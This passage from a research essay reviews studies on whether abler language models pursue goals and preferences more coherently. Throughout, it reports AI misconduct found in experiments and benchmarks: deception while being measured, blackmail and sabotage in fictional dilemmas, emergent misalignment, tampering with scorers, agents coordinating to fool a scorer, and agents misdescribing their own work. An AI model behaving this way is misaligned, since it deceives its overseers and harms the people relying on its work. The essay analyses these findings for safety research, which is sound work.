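Hägele and colleagues conceded part of this criticism in two replies, agreeing that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for safety. They also revised their public summary, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. But they defended their central argument, reasoning that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would keep producing a particular outcome that its developers did not want, so its failures would appear as bias.

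This defence works only if the test measures the outcome the secret goal is about. RobertM replied that a deceptive model might behave well while researchers are measuring it. They would then have only its ordinary mistakes to analyse, and these could be as inconsistent as any other model's.

Another commenter, David Johnston, gave a better reason to take the results seriously. If training produces a powerful general planner before it produces the right goal, the system should usually fail by achieving the wrong thing efficiently, in much the same way each time. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that training doesn't happen in that order. Johnston considers them extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems, which seems fair. The results don't suggest that one wrong goal explains these models' failures on these tasks, but few of the tasks gave a model much chance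 to pursue a goal of its own.

The conclusion also leaves out one source of wrong goals. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, where the target was a correct answer or a passed test. They expect it to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. Suppose a badly chosen reward adds a constant squared bias of 0.05 and other bias is negligible. If greater ability reduces the variance from 0.08 to 0.01, error-incoherence falls from 62% to 17%. Most of the abler model's remaining error would then come from consistently pursuing the wrong target.

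Inconsistent errors can also have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) separates three cases: the model loses track of its goal, it fails to look for information it needs, or its values are wrong for the situation. The post predicts that losing track causes most of the rise in error-incoherence over long attempts. A proposed test is to repeat the relevant information just before the model decides. If the error then disappears, the model had the right goal but had lost track of it. The rereading account from Sen Sharma and colleagues suggests one way this could happen, since the description of the goal makes up less and less of the text as the work goes on.

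### Keeping to a goal over a long task

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested how well models keep to a goal under pressure. In their main simulation, a model manages a hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages urge it to reduce emissions instead. No stock serves both aims. The researchers measured drift as

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget.

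A fund with 75% of its budget in profitable stocks and 25% in low-emission ones would have a drift of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but the newer models, all from 2025, barely drifted over 30 steps. Taken alone, this supports the idea that abler models pursue goals more steadily. But many of the newer models did worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already moved away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

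In another version, the model's instructions were to minimise emissions for 32 steps as a means to a later goal, then switch to profit. The newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the switch was due. Most invested new money in profitable stocks but didn't sell the low-emission stocks already in the fund. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps.

A third experiment changed the instructed goal from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued to pursue profit. Qwen3-235B had also continued GPT-4o-mini's mistakes when it took over from that model. A tendency to continue whatever pattern it finds in the record of earlier steps would explain both of Qwen3-235B's results more simply than attachment to a goal.

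General ability doesn't seem to explain all these differences. GPT-5-mini, a small model, recovered from GPT-4o-mini's drift more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A model's tendency to obey its original instructions over a conflicting user message also predicted its drift poorly. Differences in training may matter as much as ability. Each setting had ten runs, so the finer comparisons are uncertain.

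Models from 2026 still have trouble with very long tasks. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes agents that succeed on hard problems they can solve in one pass, but on long tasks forget earlier decisions, declare a half-finished repair complete, or gradually drift from the goal. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a fixed number of valid items from software repositories. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed many of the tasks that required 50 items, but only three of nine in each condition when the target was 100.

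Cai and colleagues see this as a failure of persistence rather than skill, because each item is easy enough for the agents to find. But success rates would fall on longer tasks even if persistence never weakened. An agent with a constant 1.1% chance of stopping early or going wrong at each item would complete 50 items 58% of the time and 100 items only 33% of the time. To show that agents become less persistent as they work, researchers would have to find that this chance rises from item to item.

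*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measured steadiness by running each task five times. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer service and general assistance tasks. Accuracy rose substantially over this period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

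The last result is less surprising given how the researchers measured consistency. For a task with success rate *p*, they used (2*p* − 1)², which is 0.64 when *p* is 10%, 0 when it is 50%, and 0.64 again when it is 90%. A weak model can therefore score as very consistent by failing the same tasks every time, and a model that improves from 10% to 50% scores as less consistent even though it reaches its goal more often.

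The agents also tended to use similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. A system with a firm goal may reach it by several routes, so this variation is not a sign of weak pursuit. But Rabanser and colleagues found that even the newest models often completed a task on one run and failed it on the next under the same conditions, which is harder to reconcile with steady pursuit.

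## Whether abler models have more consistent preferences

A unified agent would also have consistent preferences of its own, beyond the goals that users assign. Researchers test for consistency by asking models to choose between outcomes and checking whether the choices fit one ranking. Two such studies have conflicting results on whether more capable models are more consistent.

### Five hundred outcomes

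For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and made each model say which it preferred by answering "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because models sometimes favour an option for its position.

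They then fitted a utility to every outcome with a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The utility of an outcome *x* varies from one choice to the next around an average *μ*(*x*), with variance *σ*²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The first should beat the second in Φ(1) = 84% of choices, and the second should beat the third equally often. The first should then beat the third in Φ(2) = 98%. This last figure is a prediction that a model's answers can contradict. The utility functions over whole histories discussed earlier fit any behaviour at all, whereas this one can fail.

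Accuracy on choices left out of the fitting rose with models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Preference cycles, like the circular choice between three flats described earlier, became rarer. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The rate was below 1% in the largest models.

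Part of this fall may come from models becoming more decisive. In the example above, the choices follow a single ranking apart from random variation, yet sampling one answer per pair would give a cycle about 4% of the time. Doubling the gaps between the utilities would cut that rate to about 0.05% without changing the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive. Becoming more decisive is a real change in a model's preferences, but it is different from resolving conflicts between them.

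They also found two signs of consistency beyond ranking, both of which an agent that plans towards goals would show. In abler models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its possible results. The value these models gave to an intermediate situation also more closely matched the value of the outcomes it was likely to lead to.

More debatably, Mazeika and colleagues counted a model as indifferent between two outcomes when it always answered "A", whichever outcome came first. Their evidence is that utilities fit better when answers are averaged across the two orders. But averaging would improve the fit even if the habit had nothing to do with indifference, because it removes an influence unrelated to the outcomes.

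### Seven-step ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) asked whether the preferences extend to new cases. They reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of outcomes from the earlier study, changing a single feature of each. For example, the versions of one outcome might range from a very poor electricity generator to an excellent one.

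After checking, they kept 100 ladders. They compared all seven steps of each ladder with the same 30 unrelated statements, asking every question 20 times, ten in each order. This gave every model 3,000 curves, each showing how often it chose the ladder outcome over one statement as the outcome improved. A curve passed if it never fell. The table gives the share that passed for the six models tested both with and without reasoning, along with the share that showed a statistically significant trend across the steps:

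| | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

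Pass rates did not rise steadily with size among the GPT-5.4 models. Mini did better than the full model in both settings, and Nano with reasoning did better than the full model without it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed on 60.0% of curves, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output, may make the small model more consistent, but they did not test this. Reasoning raised the pass rate at every size of GPT-5.4 and in two of the other three models, but lowered it in GLM-4.5-Hybrid.

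### How strict the ladder test is

A curve fails if it has even one small dip, for example if a model chooses the ladder outcome 50% of the time at the fourth step and 48% at the fifth. There are six steps up, so if each had an independent 5% chance of a dip, 0.95⁶ = 74% of curves would pass, which is about the score of GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning. Under the same assumption of independence, the full model's 41.3% without reasoning corresponds to a 14% chance of a dip at each step.

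Ajayi and colleagues anticipated this objection and reported less strict measures. On average, the best-fitting curve that never reverses direction accounted for 93% of the variation in choice rates. Across all 16 model configurations, 77% of curves had a significant trend. A simple statistical model also predicted choices it had not seen from the step number and the comparison statement. Given one case in which the AI model chose the ladder outcome and one in which it didn't, the statistical model gave the first case a higher probability of that choice about 92% of the time, compared with 66% after the researchers shuffled the step numbers. AI models therefore respond to the improvements, usually in the right direction but with local reversals.

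The test is also lenient because a curve that stays at 100% from the first step to the last never falls, so it passes. A model that ignored the ladder and decided by the comparison statement alone would score 100%. Flat curves can be sensible, since no generator is good enough to outweigh a child's life, but they give a model little opportunity to fail. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, and its average curve was notably flat. With reasoning switched on, the share of curves with a clear trend fell in all six models, including the five whose pass rates rose. Reasoning may therefore help partly by making choices firmer, so that they no longer depend on the step. The softer fit measure improved with reasoning at all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but still placed Mini above the full model, so the lack of a size order doesn't depend on the strict criterion.

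Another possible weakness is that a model, GPT-5.5, was used to decide which ladders to keep. A ladder was kept only if GPT-5.5 picked the better step at least 95% of the time and put all seven steps in the intended order. People had reviewed the ladders beforehand and marked 35 for revision. If GPT-5.5 judges improvements in an unusual way, other models might fail because their judgments differ from its own. However, when the tested models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, their choices matched the intended order 97% of the time on average. Most reversals therefore conflict with the model's own judgment of which version is better.

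### How both results can be right

Suppose a model prefers a reliable generator to a kayak, and a kayak to a horse. A utility function fits these choices. The researchers then add an excellent generator, and the model prefers it to the reliable generator but prefers the kayak to it. The model now prefers the excellent generator to the reliable one, the reliable one to the kayak, and the kayak to the excellent one. The original outcomes contained no such cycle. A utility function can therefore fit a fixed set of choices well and still predict choices about a new variant poorly.

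The two tests also count different things. Most sets of three outcomes drawn from 500 contain very different ones, such as a child's life, a kayak and $10, which are easy to rank consistently. A ladder instead contains seven closely related outcomes. A curve that dips from 95% to 85% also fails the ladder test without creating a cycle in the model's preferences, because the model still usually chooses the ladder outcome at both steps.

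Models seem to find it easier to compare outcomes that differ in quantity than outcomes that differ in quality. To estimate how models trade off lives, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. This curve often fitted GPT-4o's preferences very closely, though they dropped the cases where it didn't. They estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Ajayi and colleagues left out outcomes that could vary only in amount, so they removed some of the cases in which models are probably most consistent.

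The two studies also tested different kinds of models. The earlier study included models with fewer than two billion parameters, which may have had trouble understanding some of the questions. In the ladder study, even the weakest instruction-trained model ordered the steps correctly 91% of the time. Consistency may rise steeply with ability until a model can reliably compare two descriptions, and then depend more on training than on ability.

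A reversal may also show a gap in a model's preferences rather than a contradiction. The person who couldn't rank the jobs in Rome and Oslo would produce reversals if forced to choose each time. Pass rates were lowest for ladders about personal freedom and religion, where outcomes are hard to compare, and highest for those about life and species. But there were only three ladders about personal freedom, one about religion, and four about life and species.

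### Where cycles come from

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) repeated the test for preference cycles with 20 newer models and real tasks. Each model chose between two Quora questions, or between two pieces of professional work, and then had to start on the one it chose. On the Quora questions, abler models tended to have fewer cycles (the cycle rate correlated at −0.67 with an index of general ability), which confirms the earlier trend.

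Position bias also affects this result. When the order of the options is random, a model that always picks the first one is in effect choosing at random, so a quarter of its sets of three will be cycles. After Wang and colleagues excluded six models with a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer significant. For the professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. They prefer the full sample because choosing by position is inconsistent whatever the reason. That is fair as a description of behaviour, but if weaker models often choose by position, some of the trend reflects abler models getting better at comparing the options, which need not mean that they have acquired firmer values.

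Cycles can also arise when a model mixes several consistent rankings. Suppose a model answers a third of the time according to the ranking A, B, C, a third according to B, C, A, and a third according to C, A, B. Each ranking is free of cycles, yet the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in two thirds of its answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that pooled answers from language models often hide such a mixture. Individual answers would then be consistent, but the model would lack the single ranking across situations that a unified agent needs.

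The evidence on whether rankings survive a change of setting is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, and placed them inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini barely changed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) varied a model's deployment context and found that the model's ranking of countries shifted. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* notes that models can also adopt characters with radically different preferences.

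A consistent ranking may reflect knowledge of what people generally value. Mazeika and colleagues found that abler models have more similar utilities, and they suspect this is because the models' training text overlaps. A model that had learned how people usually view kayaks, poverty and asteroid impacts could give consistent answers without caring about any of them.

### Whether choices predict actions

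If the rankings describe what a model is trying to bring about, they should predict what it does when nobody asks about its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but they were still answering questions about what they would choose.

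In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured five leading models' preferences among 72 entities that might receive donations, and measured the models' behaviour in separate conversations. When a user asked which of two recipients to give money to, the advice followed the model's preferences almost exactly, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less. This affects users, although advising someone to donate to X rather than Y is very close to stating a preference for X.

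The link was much weaker for the quality of work. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn a donation for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no relationship. On tasks that required acting over many steps, preferences made no detectable difference.

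Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the same link with writing. They first fitted utilities for seven models by the method of *Utility Engineering*, and these predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiments, the models also repeated some of the disturbing preferences in the original study, such as valuing atheists' lives above Christians'. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. A panel of other models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake:

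| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Explicit plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from 50%, and larger gaps in utility made no difference. The plea for effort shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. Zhou and Ackerman picked the harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them. Those outcomes show that a consequence mentioned in the instructions can affect the work, but the models' own rankings did not affect it.

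The results count against treating the fitted utilities as goals that a model pursues whenever it can, but the rankings could still reflect real preferences. Developers train models to help whoever asks, so a model could prefer one outcome and still do its best for another, just as a good surgeon operates equally carefully on patients of every nationality. The model may also give little weight to an imaginary sponsor.

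There is also evidence that models' preferences influence their behaviour against a user's wishes. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned that an estimate above a certain threshold, or in other versions below it, would trigger a donation to a good cause. Most models shifted their estimates to some degree in the direction that favoured the good cause. Claude models often revised their figures until they reached that side of the threshold, while insisting they were impartial. In another test, a user asked for a random choice between two leisure activities, and several models tended to pick the one they had said they preferred in a separate conversation. In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

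This last result conflicts with the writing experiment, perhaps because the tasks differed. Preferences seem to affect a model most clearly when it selects one answer from several, as in donation advice, estimates and supposedly random choices. Their effect on how hard a model works is less reliable. Betley and colleagues do not claim that a model pursues the same values everywhere, and many of the biases they measured were small.

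A ranking inferred from a model's decisions may describe its behaviour better than the preferences it reports. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of an illness. Separately, they asked the models whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer. They used the two answers to infer how each model weighed its possible mistakes. For instance, if missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm and deferring is not an option, a consistent doctor should diagnose it whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The models' decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent with such weights, yet all the models had trouble describing those weights when asked. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*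 (2026) found a similar mismatch in economic games, where preferences fitted to models' answers mispredicted their choices in the final round. The mispredictions were most consistent for preferences over the models' own winnings.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers ask. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let models say they were neutral or decline to answer when asked about their values. Excluding these weak preferences made the remaining stated preferences agree much better with the models' forced choices in specific situations. When models could also abstain in those situations, they did so often enough that the correlation fell to about zero or below. Many of the preferences in a complete ranking of outcomes may therefore exist only because the experiment required an answer.

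None of these comparisons covers enough models to show whether the gap between choices and actions narrows as ability rises. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who offered models a shorter and a longer version of the same task. More capable models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. Developers have no obvious reason to train for this, so it may be a preference that arose on its own. Deliberate training is a more likely source of other kinds of consistency. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, expect coherence to grow partly because developers now train models to respond in the same way to differently worded requests. If they are right, consistency could rise with ability without being caused by it, and the same might be true of goal-directedness.

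## Whether a model has one character, and whether ability decides it

A claim that a language model has stable goals could be about the model's weights, a single conversation or task, or the model's character. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they can be stored in a file. In a conversation or task, the weights process one growing text. The character is the set of traits and values that the model displays, which may be much the same in millions of conversations.

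A model's character is the most promising candidate for a unified agent, provided that the model keeps displaying the same one, because a character can outlast any conversation. The weights also stay fixed until the developer trains the model again, but the same weights can write a villain's lines or a doctor's advice. A conversation can have a definite goal, but the experiments of Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that this goal exists mainly in the text, so it would disappear when the conversation ended.

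Benchmarks mostly measure what the weights can do, and all of a model's characters use the same weights. A model needs to know chemistry to play an expert chemist convincingly, but it can use that knowledge to play a kind chemist or a cruel one. Greater general ability could therefore make every character more capable without determining which one the model plays.

Many agents in separate conversations can also pursue one aim together. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to stay isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. But the agents were all taking the same test, so a shared task could explain their common aim just as well as a shared character could.

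### Many characters or one

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and two co-authors argued that a language model is best understood as playing a part. Their example was Twenty Questions. A person thinks of an object and keeps to it, but a model may output that it has chosen an object without having settled on one. If the player asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, the model can give a different object each time, all of them compatible with its earlier replies. On this view, a model's character is unsettled in the same way, because the text so far fits many possible speakers and each new sentence narrows the range.

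This description fits a model fresh from pretraining quite well, because the model has learned to continue text by all kinds of people. A more recent view is that later training makes one of these characters far more likely than the rest. Ajayi and colleagues cite experiments in which characters corresponded to stable patterns inside the network. These patterns linked many aspects of a model's behaviour, which would make a character more than a mask.

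Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic found some support for both views in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that the unfamiliar name led the model to drop its trained character and rely on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, partly from science fiction. A more mundane explanation is that training had taught the model to behave well when it saw the word "Claude".

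They tested their idea by training a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, together with documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act. The stories were not about blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The training had apparently changed the model's predictions of how AI characters behave in general.

Even a trained character can shift during a conversation. Jhaveri and colleagues review research showing that models drift from their usual character in long conversations, and that the further they drift, the more readily they comply with harmful requests. In their own experiment, they repeatedly rejected answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model produced more expressions of frustration, and the rate at which it broke the rules by reading an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. These results don't rule out a single character,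 since a person with a stable character can also be more likely to cheat after a bad day. But predicting the model's behavior requires knowing what happened earlier in the conversation as well as which model it is.

### Narrow training with broad effects

If one character lies behind much of a model's behaviour, changing one part of that behaviour should change others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and co-workers trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards the model gave harmful advice or expressed hostility to people in about a fifth of its answers to selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original model did so in almost none. Training on the same code had no such effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a lesson on computer security.

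Jhaveri and colleagues describe a similar result from 2025, in which models learned to cheat on training tasks and then became more willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but did not develop the other misconduct. The proposed explanation is that models learn from pretraining to associate cheating with being untrustworthy in other ways, and that permission to cheat removes that association.

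Some arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose that a model gives 99% of its weight to an ordinary character and 1% to a malicious one. The malicious character supplies insecure code without warning in 90% of cases, and the ordinary one does so by mistake in 5%. Each such example multiplies the odds in favour of the malicious character by 0.9/0.05 = 18. The odds start at 1 to 99, so after *n* examples they are

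18ⁿ / 99,

which puts the malicious character at 15% after one example, 77% after two and 98% after three. If the user has asked for insecure code for a lesson, both characters supply it equally often. The odds are then multiplied by 1, and the malicious character stays at 1% however many examples the model sees.

Real training adjusts weights in small steps and may not follow this rule exactly. The trained GPT-4o also still answered most of the questions acceptably, so training seems more likely to have changed a mixture of characters than to have replaced one character with another. But the calculation explains why the same code could have broad effects in one setting and hardly any in the other.

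Changing a model's internal activity can also affect different kinds of misconduct at once. In one experiment that Jhaveri and colleagues cite, researchers strengthened a pattern associated with desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its blackmail rate rose from 22% to 72%, and its rate of cheating on tasks rose from 5% to 70%. However, the same pattern is active when the desperate person is the user or someone in a story, and it changes with the passage the model is processing. It is therefore probably not a lasting trait of the model, though the model could draw on it in constructing a character.

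### Good conduct that does not spread

Training a model to behave well often has much narrower effects. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than the result of one experiment, but Lindsey's team studies what happens inside models and investigates the causes of Claude's misconduct.

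Kutasov and colleagues report that almost all of the relevant training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations, and that the good conduct it taught did not carry over reliably to tasks in which the models used tools. When the researchers later added descriptions of tools to the training conversations, misconduct in the fictional dilemmas fell substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the users' requests. A model that behaves well in conversation but worse when it has tools has a less unified character than its conversations suggest.

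Their comparison of training methods shows more precisely what carries over. Each row of the table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct across three dilemmas after further training. A token is a piece of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one.

| Further training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
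| Similar examples with better ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the second row, every example showed the right behaviour in a situation very like the test, yet the training removed only a third of the misconduct. Training on the advice in the last row was more effective with a tenth of the text, even though the user faced the dilemma in those examples and the AI only discussed it. The quality of the discussion was crucial. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution, misconduct was 19%.

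The advice also improved the model's conduct in a separate automated audit of many other situations, while training on the dilemmas themselves did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, hardly ever chose blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, in situations unlike its training.

The calculation with two characters suggests why. An AI that refuses to blackmail someone might be honest in general, or it might only have learned to avoid this particular trap. Either would refuse, so the refusal hardly changes the odds between them. A careful explanation of why blackmail is wrong is much more likely to come from the honest character. This would also explain why bad examples seem to spread more easily than good ones. Nearly every character behaves well most of the time, so an example of good behaviour is weaker evidence of which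 character produced it than an example of unprovoked harm, which few would commit.

An experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also fits this account. They first trained models on documents discussing how an AI should behave, then on examples of that behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed, presumably because the documents had given them different explanations for the same behaviour.

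This suggests that pretraining gives models a set of connected traits, though not necessarily a single character. It also suggests that training affects many behaviours at once when the examples point clearly to one of those traits. When they don't, a developer may correct one behaviour without changing the others.

### Cheating rates

If general ability determined character, equally capable models would behave alike, and more capable models would consistently behave better or worse than less capable ones. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, allows a rough comparison. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team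 was still using and did not report it.

Gray Swan and Faisal give these results for nine of the 20 models:

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
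| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The margins of error are wide, so the order of the models that cheated least is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's true cheating rate, for example, could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between these models and the two that cheated in over half of their runs is far too large to be due to chance.

An average over scenarios can't show whether cheating is a general trait. A model would score 4% if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a pattern closer to the first case on a different benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs overall, but its rate was close to zero in almost every scenario and substantial in only two. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as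 often as Fable 5.2 on that benchmark, although the two tied in Gray Swan's test.

peralice, who calls the work tentative, also found that Fable 5.2 sometimes misdescribed its own solutions, and that it seemed to do this and to exploit weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 did. If so, the newer model had largely given up one kind of dishonesty while keeping others, which is hard to explain by a single trait of honesty that had simply become stronger.

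Ability can also affect cheating in opposite directions. A more capable model notices more shortcuts, but it can more often succeed without them and may better understand what the user wants. Suppose a weak model finds a shortcut in 20% of runs and takes 90% of those it finds, while a strong model finds one in 90% of runs and takes 20%. Both cheat in 18% of runs. The strong model has a much lower propensity to cheat when it finds a shortcut, but the overall cheating rate doesn't show this.

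### Separating conduct from ability

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and co-workers, introduced a systematic way to check whether a safety benchmark mostly measures ability. They used the first principal component of many models' scores on ordinary benchmarks as a capability score for each model, then correlated it with the models' scores on each safety benchmark. If the correlation is high, a developer can raise the safety score just by building a more capable model, and might present this as progress in safety. Ren and co-workers found high correlations for several benchmarks, including a well-known test of truthfulness, and low or negative ones for others.

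*Safety, or Just Capability?* found that newer safety benchmarks for agents correlated only weakly with one another. If models differed mainly in a single trait of good conduct, and the benchmarks measured it well, these correlations should be much higher. Gray Swan's rankings also change from test to test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in documents, as Faisal notes, but they cheated more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. However, resisting hidden instructions is partly a skill, so a model could be bad at it without having bad intentions.

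A high correlation between ability and conduct would still be hard to interpret, because developers differ in both. Imagine two companies with three models each:

| | Capability score | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 60, 70, 80 | 5%, 2%, 5% |
| Company B | 30, 40, 50 | 45%, 42%, 45% |

Capability and cheating correlate at −0.88 across all six models, but the correlation within each company is exactly zero. Company A builds more capable models and also trains them more carefully, though nothing in the example connects the two. Gray Swan's results could contain a similar pattern, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Comparing models from the same company only partly solves this problem. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic may have changed its safety training between the two as well as making the newer model more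 capable.

Cheating can distort the capability score too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. One way they cheated was by searching the internet for published solutions. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. If a researcher correlated cheating with scores like these, part of the correlation would exist only because cheating had raised the scores.

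The same study shows how much conduct can vary while ability stays the same. Strict instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after being told not to. Each model had only 23 tasks, so one extra case raises its rate by more than four percentage points, and some of these increases may be due to chance. The overall fall is too large to be due to chance, and the models themselves did not change.

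Training can produce similar changes that don't depend on the instructions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed further training to correct ten faults in a model, including deception and flattery of users. The best methods significantly reduced each fault and largely preserved the model's general capability. They also worked beyond the tests the agents had used, on another benchmark and in longer conversations. A developer can therefore change a model's conduct considerably while its score on the general factor stays about the same.

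Ability could still affect how well such training works, since a more capable model may more easily grasp what a set of examples has in common. Chen and colleagues found that the methods the agents developed for one model also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. A better test would give the same training to models that differ only in ability and compare how far the improvement spreads to situations outside the training.

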